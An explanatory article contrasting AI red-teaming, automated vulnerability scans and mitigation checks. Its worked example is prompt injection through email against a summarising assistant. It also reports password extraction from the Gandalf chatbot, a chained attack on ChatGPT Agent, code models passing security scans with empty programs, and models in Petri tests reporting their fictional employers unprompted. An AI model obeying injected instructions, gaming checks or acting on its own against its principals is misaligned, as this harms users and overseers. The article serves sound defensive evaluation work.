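# Red-team findings and mitigation checks: finding weaknesses in AI systems and verifying that defences work

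## What do red-teaming, vulnerability scanning and mitigation checks each set out to show?

Red-teaming, vulnerability scanning and mitigation checks test an artificial intelligence (AI) system for safety and security failures. In red-teaming, people lead an organised attempt, often helped by software, to make a system fail as an adversary or an unlucky user might. A vulnerability scan automatically runs a stored or generated set of known kinds of attack and scores the results. A mitigation check tests whether a protective measure has the effect claimed for it without interfering too much with legitimate use. All three have roots in computer security, and testers can use the same attack in any of them. They differ in the question testers want to answer, and therefore in what testers can conclude from the results.

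To illustrate the difference, suppose a company offers an assistant that reads a user's email and writes summaries. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. An outsider sends the user a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to show the user a malicious link. If the assistant obeys instead of summarising the message, the user sees the link inside a tool they trust. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

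A team that scans the assistant checks whether any known attack works. Its software sends the assistant a few hundred prepared messages, each with a hidden instruction of a known kind, and records which summaries contain the link. Red-teamers try to find out how much a particular adversary could achieve, in this case a stranger who can email the user but cannot log in to anything. The stranger may be able to do something worse than insert a link. If the assistant can also search old mail or draft replies, a red team will want to know whether a stranger's message can trigger those functions.

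Suppose the company then changes the assistant so that it drops links from its summaries unless the sender is in the user's address book. The mitigation check tests whether malicious links still reach the user after this change, and whether users still get the links they need, such as the one in a delivery notice from a shop they have never written to.

A finding is a documented failure, with the steps that produced it, the system version and the harm that could follow. A log line reading "link shown" is not enough on its own. A mitigation is anything a team does to reduce a risk. It can be a fix, which is a change made in response to a particular finding, or a defence, which is a standing protection such as refusal training, a filter, a permission limit or an isolated environment. The rule about links began as a fix, and it becomes a defence once it applies to every later message. Its drawback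 is over-refusal, where the system refuses or blocks a legitimate request. It would also help the company to keep the original malicious message as a regression test, a stored test that it reruns after every change to see whether an old failure has returned or a new one has appeared. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place.

### Existence claims and claims of protection

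A single case in which a hidden instruction puts the malicious link in front of a user is enough to show that the weakness exists, however many other attempts fail. The testers still have to check that the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) was right, and that the assistant they tested matches the one customers use.

A weakness exists if at least one possible attack succeeds, but the new rule protects users only if every possible attack fails. Testers can try only a finite sample of attacks. One success proves that a weakness exists and refutes the claim of protection, while a run of failures, however long, settles neither claim. For an email assistant, the sample is bound to be a tiny fraction of the possible attacks, since a message can hold almost any text in any language, and the attacks that matter most may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

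Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same message may produce the link on one run and not on the next. A tester who sends a message once and sees no link has therefore learned little even about that message. It is better to treat *f(a)* as a probability, and a defender can usually hope to show only that success is rare. Testers express this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful under a stated set of goals, number of tries and scoring rule.

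A claim of protection is testable only if it has a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. The threat model narrows *A* enough for testers to explore it seriously. A competent team can try to break the claim "A stranger with one week, who can send email but cannot see the summaries, will rarely get a malicious link shown", but not "The assistant is safe from prompt injection", which doesn't specify an attacker. How well testing supports the claim then depends on how hard the testers looked for the worst case within the threat model. Testing with adaptive attacks, which testers design or adjust in response to the defence, gives stronger support than testing with a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks chosen without regard to the defence.

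Engineers can avoid the sampling problem in some cases, though not as many as one would like, by reading the program that displays the summaries. If it has no means of displaying a clickable link, then no wording of the hidden instruction can produce one. This conclusion covers every attack in *A*, but it applies only to links. An attacker could still have the assistant give out a fraudulent telephone number.

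### Where the terms come from

People in computer security have long worried that attackers can try things testers don't. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) observed that testers often have to narrow a test's scope because time is short, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need. The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115, also draws the main distinction used here, between assessments that focus on verifying that a security control meets its requirements and those that aim to identify and validate weaknesses an attacker could exploit. In security, a "control" is a protective measure, which corresponds closely to a "mitigation".

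The scanners Scarfone and colleagues described identify a machine's operating system and main applications and match them against a database of known vulnerabilities. This is quick and broad, but it mostly catches what they called surface vulnerabilities, weaknesses that exist in isolation from any others. Several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one, so a scanner that rates each as low-risk may leave the assessor "falsely confident". Scanners can also overstate a risk. In one example from the paper, a scanner marks a file server as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted, although the organisation uses that server only for anonymous public downloads and nobody enters a password.

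Penetration testers go further by exploiting a weakness to confirm that it exists. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. Testers can also learn how sophisticated an attacker would have to be and whether the defenders notice the attack. Penetration testing takes skilled labour and can damage the target, so the guide suggests that a test once a year may be enough, with regular scanning in between.

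NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) lists each practice separately, with scanning as control RA-5. The current wording appears in *Risk Assessment*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. Organisations must scan on a schedule they define and again when new vulnerabilities are identified, using tools whose list of vulnerabilities they can readily update. An optional addition requires them to define the breadth and depth of the scan's coverage. Both provisions reflect the fact that a scan can find only the vulnerabilities on its list when it runs.

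Penetration testing is NIST's control CA-8. NIST says testers can use it to determine how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. Like a threat model, these constraints limit what the result covers. A penetration test can show that a system resisted two people for a fortnight, but not that it would resist adversaries without such limits.

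The mitigation check descends from control CA-2, on control assessments, which requires assessors to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The email assistant's rule about links could easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. The rule might be missing from the phone version of the product, or be present there but overlook links in certain message formats. It might also remove every link it should, while users still reach the malicious site because the summary advises them to search for it by name. A test that confirms only that the rule is in place and running would miss this last failure, which is the one the company cares about. An enhancement to CA-2 also calls for independent assessors, who do not assess their own work.

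The name "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

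### Definitions for AI systems

NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, and adds that testers frequently work with the system's developers and under controlled conditions. The definition doesn't cover whether a defence works. It would fit an automated scan about as well as a month's work by a team of specialists, since a scan is also structured and looks for flaws.

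The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop the most capable AI models, sorts evaluations by method and, separately, by objective in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Red-teaming is a method, as are benchmark tests and controlled trials with human subjects. Safeguard evaluations are defined by their objective, which is to assess the potentially harmful capabilities that remain once safety measures are in place. Some look for general ways past all the safeguards. Others focus on one domain, for example by testing whether the safeguards stop a model from giving information that would help someone create a novel pathogen. The Forum recommends running safeguard evaluations after fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), and again when the training data or mitigations change or when the model is fine-tuned further, gains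 a new tool or is built into a larger system.

A safeguard evaluation is the closest thing in the AI literature to a control assessment, but it is not quite a mitigation check, because it measures only the harmful capability that remains with the safeguards on. A proper mitigation check also measures what the same attacks, made with the same effort, achieve with the safeguards off, so that testers can attribute any difference to the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's "maximal capability evaluations", which precede the safeguards, are an imperfect baseline because testers may use every available tool in them, including fine-tuning, whereas safeguard evaluations rely mainly on prompts. If harmful capability appears lower in the safeguard evaluation, part of the difference may come from the weaker attack.

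### Why the words get mixed up

Some of the confusion predates AI. In NIST's catalogue, vulnerability scanning and "malicious user testing" are among the forms a control assessment can take, and organisations can use the results of red-team exercises to assess how effective their controls are. The same technique can therefore be used to find weaknesses or to check defences. When red-teamers attack the email assistant after the rule about links is added, they are using a red-team method to carry out a mitigation check. If they succeed, they have a new finding and have also refuted the claim made for the rule. If they fail, they can report only that their team found no way past the rule in the time it had.

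The meaning of "scan" has also shifted. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025), written by two employees of a security firm, describes a vulnerability assessment as a broad search for potential weaknesses that does not actively exploit them. It might record that a system uses an outdated software library but would not show how anyone could break in through it. The paper treats penetration tests as deeper than vulnerability assessments, and full red-team engagements as deeper still. Many scans of language models do not fit this scheme, because the software sends the attack and scores the reply. If the automatic scoring is correct, a hit from such a scan is closer to a demonstrated failure than a hit from a version check. Like the older kind, however, these scans depend on known attacks.

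The public came to hear of red-teaming through a competition that the White House co-hosted at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, mostly by typing prompts meant to make them misbehave. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out afterwards that such prompting is more like stress-testing software than like a cyber red team's simulated intrusion. It also warned that organisations mean different things by "red-teaming", so a model that "has been red-teamed" is not necessarily safe and secure.

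Automation also makes red-teaming harder to distinguish from scanning. Majumdar and colleagues judge that a large proportion of the testing called AI red-teaming could be structured and automated, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some companies already run automated red-teaming exercises. A product that sends a stored set of attacks and scores the replies is a scan, even if its vendor calls it red-teaming. Software that composes new attacks based on earlier replies is harder to classify. For such software, a record of the attacks it ran, the version it tested and how long it ran is more important than the label.

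### The dispute over what AI red-teaming is

Researchers also disagree about what AI red-teaming ought to be. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and that both communities would do better if they treated it as one. Attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. In the case of the email assistant, a malicious message passes through a mail server, a model and a display program, and testers who only converse with the model will never discover what the display program does with a link.

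In support, they compare 99 publications on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported exploiting conventional software or going through the preparatory stages of cyber red-teaming, such as agreeing terms before the engagement, scanning and vulnerability analysis. The two practices may differ less than the publications suggest, because companies do not publish everything they do. CSET noted in 2023 that Google had described red-team work that included copying or stealing a model and planting hidden triggers in one.

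Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software. Its proponents want separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for people who report them, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. Their reply seems too quick, because by their own account many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, whereas a small change to the code often fixes a conventional one. They can point to conventional flaws that are just as hard to fix, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, but the difference in how often this happens matters for mitigation checks. A check can come close to a yes-or-no answer when a patch removes the flaw, but it has to measure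 how much harder attacks have become when a mitigation only impedes them.

Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI companies have narrowed red-teaming to a search for flaws in models they have already built. They say it was originally an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenges the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carries it out. They want red teams to work on a system from its inception to its retirement, with lawyers, managers and specialists in the relevant field taking part. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the email assistant, the team might discuss why a summary should ever display a stranger's link. That could remove the weakness before an attacker or a tester had tried anything, but it would not demonstrate a failure or provide evidence that a defence holds.

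Both papers argue that current AI red-teaming concentrates too much on the model and has too little of the discipline of cybersecurity, but they disagree about what defines red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues define it as imitating a realistic adversary, while Majumdar and colleagues object that cybersecurity itself turned red-teaming into a strictly adversarial exercise. The adversarial definition is more useful for interpreting test results, because a finding means little until one knows who could cause the failure and with what access. However, it can miss failures that involve no adversary, such as when a user acts on a badly wrong summary of an honest email.

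### The three activities compared

| | Vulnerability scan | Red-teaming | Mitigation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does any known attack work on this system? | What could an adversary, or an unlucky user, make this system do? | Does the fix or defence have the effect claimed for it, at an acceptable cost? |
| Input | A set of attacks of known kinds, an automatic judge, access to the system | A threat model, skilled people, time, access to the system | A specific claim, a threat model, the system with and without the mitigation, attacks, ordinary requests |
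| Output | A score for each attempt, and attack success rates by kind of attack | Findings | Attack success rates with and without the mitigation, the rate of over-refusal, any new findings |
| Strongest justified conclusion | These attacks did or did not succeed against this version, according to this judge | These failures exist, and someone with the stated access can cause them | Within the threat model, the mitigation cut the success of the attacks tried by this much, at this cost to legitimate use |
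| Typical misreading | "The scan came back clean, so the system is secure." | "A red team has been through it, so the serious weaknesses are all known." | "The original attack no longer works, so the weakness is gone." |

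## What does an automated vulnerability scan of an AI system do, and what does a clean result mean?

When a company says its AI system passed a scan, it may mean either of two tests. A component scan checks the system's model files, source code and software libraries for known flaws without running the system. A behavioural scan sends test prompts to the running system and scores the replies, as the email assistant's team did with its few hundred prepared messages. A component scan of that assistant might find an outdated program for opening attachments, but it would miss a malicious link in a summary, because the link appears only when the model reads a message.

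### Scanning files, code and components

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Microsoft AI Red Team, 2025) describes a typical component flaw. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for converting and editing video. Someone who could upload a video could have used a flaw in the old version to reach internal resources. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment.

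The flaw was in ordinary software, not the AI model, so the fix is simple to confirm. An engineer can compare the installed version with the release that removed the flaw, upload the original malicious video again, and check that the isolated program cannot open network connections. Each check should give the same yes-or-no answer every time. Microsoft's team reports the fix but does not report a retest. The isolation should limit the damage even if the update missed something.

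Model files need scanning for a different reason. Developers often download models that other people have trained, and some file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as a computer loads the model. Peterson (2025), who works in marketing for the AI security company TrojAI, writes in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming* that a file scan gives a definitive answer, safe or unsafe, whereas a model may reply differently each time it receives the same prompt. "Definitive" is too strong, since she also compares file scanning to antivirus software, which catches only known threats. A scanner that follows fixed rules will give the same answer each time it examines the same file, but that answer can be wrong.

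Scanners that follow fixed rules can also give different results on the same code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three widely used code scanners on Python programs that a language model wrote for a public set of 1,140 tasks. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, modified with a technique meant to make its code more secure. The security score, which is the share of programs in which a scanner found no vulnerability, was 0.9877 with CodeQL, 0.7482 with Bandit and 0.6535 with Bearer, so CodeQL flagged about 14 programs and Bearer about 395. The study tested code written by a model, not a model's behaviour in conversation, but it shows how much a clean result can depend on the choice of scanner.

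To see which scanners were more accurate, Dai and colleagues manually checked a small sample of programs written by another model. Of the 21 programs with a real vulnerability, CodeQL caught 2, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Bearer also raised 6 false alarms, while CodeQL raised none. The researchers also tried two large language models as scanners. One of them, Llama 3.3, flagged every program in the sample, so it missed no vulnerable programs but did nothing to distinguish them from safe ones.

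Some programs passed the security tests because they did almost nothing. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working but vulnerable program. With CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model towards secure code, it wrote only the lines that import libraries and name the function, which would pass every security test but do nothing useful.

### A behavioural scan, step by step

garak is a free behavioural scanner that the chip company NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending them data and analysing what comes back.

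The operator first connects garak to the target, which can be any software that replies to text with text, from a bare model to a finished product. For the email assistant, the operator would write a small connector that delivers each test prompt as an email and collects the summary.

garak then runs its probes. Each probe aims at a single kind of weakness, and a run can involve thousands of prompts. The 2024 collection included probes for prompt injection, for requests to write malware and for the reproduction of training data. One probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and wait for programmers to install whatever is there. The operator can also add variations, which garak's developers call "buffs". These paraphrase the prompts, for example, or translate them into another language and back, in case the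 target resists only one form of words. Because models reply partly by chance, garak collects ten replies to each prompt by default, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the guide that comes with the software.

Next, garak passes the replies to its detectors, which assess them automatically. Some detectors search for keywords, such as a phrase that a model tends to produce once an attack has worked. Others are classifiers trained to recognise features such as toxic text. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name in a public repository.

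The scan produces a full report with every prompt, reply and score, a shorter "hit log" of the attempts that a detector counted as successful, and a summary page that groups the results by type of weakness. A clean row on screen might read 840/840, which means that the target gave 840 replies and all of them, in NVIDIA's words, "seemed to behave OK".

A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful over time because developers train their models to resist prompts that have become public. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a good score on the list eventually becomes weak evidence of how a model handles the attacks people currently use. They therefore added a probe in which a small language model converses with the target and writes each message in response to the last reply. In five-exchange conversations meant to elicit toxic text, the probe achieved a toxicity rate of 26.7% against OPT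 6.7B, an open model, but only 2.9% against GPT-4 and 1.0% against GPT-3.5. The low rates may be partly because the attacking model had learned from a public dataset that developers had also used to train their models against such failures.

### Assembling an attack with PyRIT

Garak runs all its probes by default, so an operator only has to name the target and start the program. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, takes more work to use because the operator has to choose a goal and build an attack to reach it. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe six components in *PyRIT*. Datasets supply prompts, converters change their form (from text to speech, for instance), and targets deliver them. Scorers rate the replies, and a memory stores every exchange. An orchestrator combines the other components into an attack, which may be a single message or a long conversation that several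 language models write and revise.

This design would suit the email assistant because a PyRIT target can be a program that sends emails or places text on a web page for a model to read, as well as a chat window. A red-teamer could set the goal of getting a particular link into a summary, let a language model write and revise the emails, and have a scorer check each summary for the link. The test would cover far fewer kinds of weakness than garak's probes, but it would focus on the one this company is worried about.

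Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game has ten levels, each with stronger protections than the last. They used GPT-4o as the attacker. It could only chat with Gandalf, which did not retain earlier exchanges, though PyRIT recorded them all. GPT-4o obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4. It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to the software, since the researchers had given GPT-4o instructions that suggested several tactics, and different instructions might have got it through more or fewer levels. To interpret a claim that a product "was tested with PyRIT", a reader therefore needs to know who set up the test and what goal they gave it.

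Microsoft's red-teamers had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by the time they published its design. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* credits PyRIT with their shift from fully manual probing to red-teaming supported by automation. The red-teamers still choose the goals, so PyRIT is better described as a tool for them than as a scanner.

### What newer scanners cover

In 2024, garak's probes were only in English, and Derczynski and colleagues said it did not cover flaws in the wider system, such as weak access controls. The software has changed a good deal since then. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, a third-party assessment, lists three releases between May and September 2026, the latest being version 0.17.0.

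One addition is a probe for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools such as a search function or an email account. According to garak's documentation, a language model reads the agent's purpose and its list of tools, or prompts the agent for the list if the operator has not supplied one. The model then looks for a weakness in each tool and attacks over several turns. According to the page on garak's matching detector, a judge model reads each of the agent's replies and decides whether the attack worked. Replies are imperfect evidence, because an agent may claim to have forwarded an email when it has not, or forward one without mentioning it. A log of outgoing mail would show whether the email was sent.

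When a scan uses models as attacker and judge, garak's developers recommend using different models for the attacker, the target and the judge, because a model that fills more than one of these roles may cause false negatives, which are successful attacks that the judge misses.

*New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*, from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing tools, compares two of its scanners. One is open-source, which the company describes as basic testing with nine static detectors. The other is a commercial product that has more than 40 probes and changes tactics during a conversation. Giskard's release notes, *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025), add that the new scanner adapts its tests to an agent's tools. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they don't include a measurement of how many weaknesses the new scanner finds that the old one missed.

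### How often the judges are wrong

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of this kind. It compared garak, PyRIT, the open-source version of Giskard, and CyberSecEval, a scanner from Meta that concentrates on insecure and malicious code. All four were 2024 versions, so the results don't show what a team would get from these products today. The researchers ran the scanners against four language models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to measure how often each scanner's judge was right.

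The table gives the results for GPT-4o on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions.

| Scanner (2024 version) | Jailbreak prompts | Reported attack success rate | Margin of error from hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o looks easy to jailbreak from garak's figure and fairly resistant from Giskard's. The judges' errors are too small to explain the gap, most of which probably comes from the scanners using different attacks. Brokman and colleagues found that scanners relying mainly on stored prompts had more effective attacks than those that had a language model write attacks during the test. They also found that scoring was more reliable in the scanners that used language models as judges.

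Garak had the worst error rate, which Brokman and colleagues put at 37% "in detecting successful attacks". This most naturally means that garak's detectors missed more than a third of the attacks that worked. In one of the paper's examples, a rule-based judge treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it misclassified a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. In another, a garak detector missed a successful attack because it expected a colon after a certain word and the model had left it out.

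Language models used as judges made subtler mistakes. One identified harmful advice in a reply but passed it because the reply also contained a refusal. Giskard's judge made the opposite error. It marked a good refusal to help with hacking a school's computers as a failure because the reply did not offer users a way to make a report, which nobody had asked for.

Mistakes of this sort tend to recur, which makes a clean result less reassuring. A detector that requires a colon will miss every reply without one, however often the operator repeats the scan, because repetition only addresses chance variation in the target's replies. If a detector instead missed 37% of successful attacks at random, the probability of it missing all of five successes would be only 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%, so a clean result would still be fairly reassuring.

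garak's hit log is no help here, because it lists only the successes that a detector noticed. After a clean scan it is empty. To find a missed success, someone has to open the full report and read a sample of the replies that the detectors passed. A sample with hand labels also makes it possible to measure the detector. The method in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses the F1 score, a single number that combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real failures it catches. The software adds a 95% confidence interval if there are at least 50 samples. With measurements like these a team can correct a reported attack success rate for the judge's errors.

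### What a clean result supports

If the email assistant's scan comes back clean, the company can say only that the probes it ran against this version of the assistant, in this configuration, produced no reply that the detectors flagged as a failure.

The version matters because a model may withstand an attack only because it is too weak to follow it. NVIDIA's guide compares two models on prompts that disguise their instructions with various encodings. Only two of the encodings worked on an older GPT-3 model, probably because it could not decode the rest, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. If the company behind the email assistant had a clean scan for this reason, switching to a better model could make the assistant vulnerable even if its defences stayed the same.

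Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for models from the company Cohere because its interface rejected prompts as too toxic. If an operator counted these rejections as passes, the scan would measure the interface and the model together, and an attacker who could reach the model another way might have more success.

A target can also pass by being useless, like the empty programs that passed the code scans. garak includes a dummy target that always returns blank text. This target fails the tests that require an answer and presumably passes most of the others. An assistant that returned blank summaries would never show anyone a malicious link, so a clean result means little unless the team has also sent the assistant ordinary emails and read its responses.

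Grades also need careful interpretation because some are relative to other models. Recent versions of garak report a relative score alongside the attack success rate and place both on a five-point scale. The relative score is a Z-score, *z* = (*p* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *p* is the target's pass rate, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates for a set of other recently tested models. If those models pass 60% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a target that passes 80% has a score of +2. The target is far better than average but still fails one attempt in five. According to garak's *Calibration*, the score also depends on which models the developers include in the comparison, so it can change when they revise the set, even if the target has stayed the same.

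Scans are good for trying many attacks at little cost. In the comparison by Brokman and colleagues, garak had almost 4,000 prompts, more than a red team would want to type by hand, and the software itself is free. Microsoft's red-teamers value testing at scale partly because it lets them estimate how likely a failure is, which they cannot do from a single successful attack. A scan also catches cases where a product is still vulnerable to an attack that has been public for years.

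Comparing versions of the same system is perhaps the best use of a scan. If a team runs the same probes and detectors on last month's assistant and on this month's, and the attack success rate rises from 2% to 9%, something has probably changed for the worse, even if neither figure is accurate. Derczynski and colleagues, who created garak, wrote in 2024 that it would be pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, since operators customise each run and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. Their objection is strong against ranking unrelated products, but much weaker when one team repeats the same tests on its own product.

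The judge's errors do not always cancel out in such a comparison. On one group of prompts, garak's margin of error was 13.2% for GPT-4o and 26.4% for Cohere's Command R, so a new model with a different style of reply can shift the score without being any safer or less safe. Two code scanners, Bearer and Bandit, disagreed even about the direction of a change. After Dai and colleagues applied a security technique, Bearer's scores for two models fell while Bandit's improved. A team that sees a sudden change should therefore read some of the replies behind it before drawing a conclusion, and can keep any real failures as regression tests.

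## What does a red-team finding prove, and what does it leave unknown?

A red-team finding proves that someone with a stated kind of access made a particular version of a system fail in a particular way. It does not show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, why it happened, or how many similar failures the team missed. Answering those questions requires different kinds of tests.

### From a possible harm to a documented finding

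*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025, draws on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's red team tested over 100 products. The team describes its cases under five headings. The system is the model or product under test. The actor is the person the red team imitates, who may be a criminal or a user who means no harm. Tactics, techniques and procedures, a phrase from computer security, are the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the steps needed to reproduce the attack. The weakness is whatever lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

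The red-teamers recommend starting with the impact, even though it comes last in the write-up, because a team that starts from a favourite attack may find a failure that matters to nobody. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it, choose the harms that could plausibly result, and then work backwards to the ways an actor could cause them. This rules out some attacks, such as disguised messages that a small model could not decode. The setting matters as much as the model, since the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

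The table applies the five headings to two of Microsoft's examples, an email assistant much like the one in the earlier sections and an image generator.

| | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | A product that summarises a user's email | A model that makes pictures from text |
| Actor | A scammer who can send the user an email | An average user |
| Technique | Prompt injection | Ordinary requests that leave people's gender open |
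| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its instructions from the text it is reading | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |

The scheme works even for the image generator case, which has no attacker, and it is good at making a team state who gets hurt and how. But Microsoft's published case studies don't give the system's version or the time the team spent, and an outsider would need both to reproduce a finding or judge how hard it was to find.

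### Why red-teaming is not benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. One lesson in Microsoft's report is that red-teaming differs from benchmarking. People can write a benchmark only for a harm that someone has already defined, and a model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody has defined yet.

In one of the report's examples, Microsoft's red-teamers suspected that the latest models had become persuasive enough to help scammers. They used ordinary access to a model and readily available speech software to build a prototype that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim and try to talk them into a scam. A benchmark that counts offensive replies would have missed this risk, because a skilled scammer is polite. The prototype shows that a scammer could build such a system, but not how many people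 would fall for it.

In another operation, the team posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who said they intended to harm themselves. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests, which will describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity. A benchmark for this harm would need the same definitions.

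Benchmarks are better than red-team findings for comparing models. If one red team finds twelve failures in one model and another finds five in a second, the second model may be safer, or its testers may have had less time. A benchmark avoids this problem by testing both models on the same prompts, and it takes much less human effort to run.

### What a harmful reply leaves open

According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, when a prompt produces a reply that seems harmful, it remains unknown how likely the same or a similar prompt is to produce harm again, why the prompt worked, and which other kinds of prompt would work too. It also remains unknown whether the reply counts as harmful, which can be subjective enough to need a detailed written policy.

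The report treats the cause of the failure and the other prompts that would trigger it as a single unknown because both come from our poor understanding of what happens inside a model. But in practice, the email assistant's team could send hundreds of variants of the malicious message, in other languages or from other senders, and learn a good deal about which ones work without learning why. This would be enough to show that a fix for the original wording was too narrow, but the engineers would still not know what to change instead.

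A team also needs to know how severe the failure is and whether it can reach a real user. Microsoft's red-teamers say the severity of traditional security flaws is usually straightforward to rate. An episode in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) suggests that severity is harder to rate when an AI agent is involved. OpenAI let experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the experts understand the design, and they later attacked the released product. They found two security flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could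 reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

If the experts had stopped after, say, the first week, they might have recorded two low-severity flaws. Because they attacked the released product, they also showed that the failure could reach users. A harmful reply from a model tested outside the product is weaker evidence of that, since the product may filter out the reply or give outsiders no way to send the prompt.

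Reach also depends on how often the triggering situation comes up. Suppose the email assistant gets a payment deadline wrong in one summary out of 10,000, and users ask for a million summaries of bills each month. About 100 people a month would see a wrong deadline. A jailbreak that works every time may do less harm if only a handful of people ever try it. Microsoft's red-teamers consider harmful content probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an adversary has worked to get it.

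### From a finding to a measurement

To measure how often a failure occurs, a team has to name the behaviour, write a rule for scoring it, and generate many cases in which it could occur. Microsoft's red-teamers did this on a small scale with an image generator. They wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the genders of the people in the pictures by hand.

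Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two free tools that automate more of this work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the first, which is for exploration. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of a scenario and what to try in it. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools for the target model and makes up the results when the target uses them. If a line of conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can go back and try another. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the target deceived the user, so that the researcher can read the most worrying transcripts first.

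Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. The company warns that the average scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. If only 10 of the 111 gave a model an opportunity to deceive, a model that deceived every time would have a rate of only 9%. Comparisons between models are more informative, but they also depend on the judge. GPT-5 seemed to be lenient when judging OpenAI's models, including itself.

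Some of the transcripts showed models reporting apparent wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for. The researchers read examples from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four factors that might explain the behaviour, and varied them in controlled tests. Models reported more often when they acted on their own rather than as someone's assistant, and when the company's leaders were implicated. Suspicious hints in the documents measurably affected only two of the models. Some models occasionally reported a company for something explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly responding to the narrative pattern. The tests partly explain why the failure happens by identifying circumstances that change the behaviour, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

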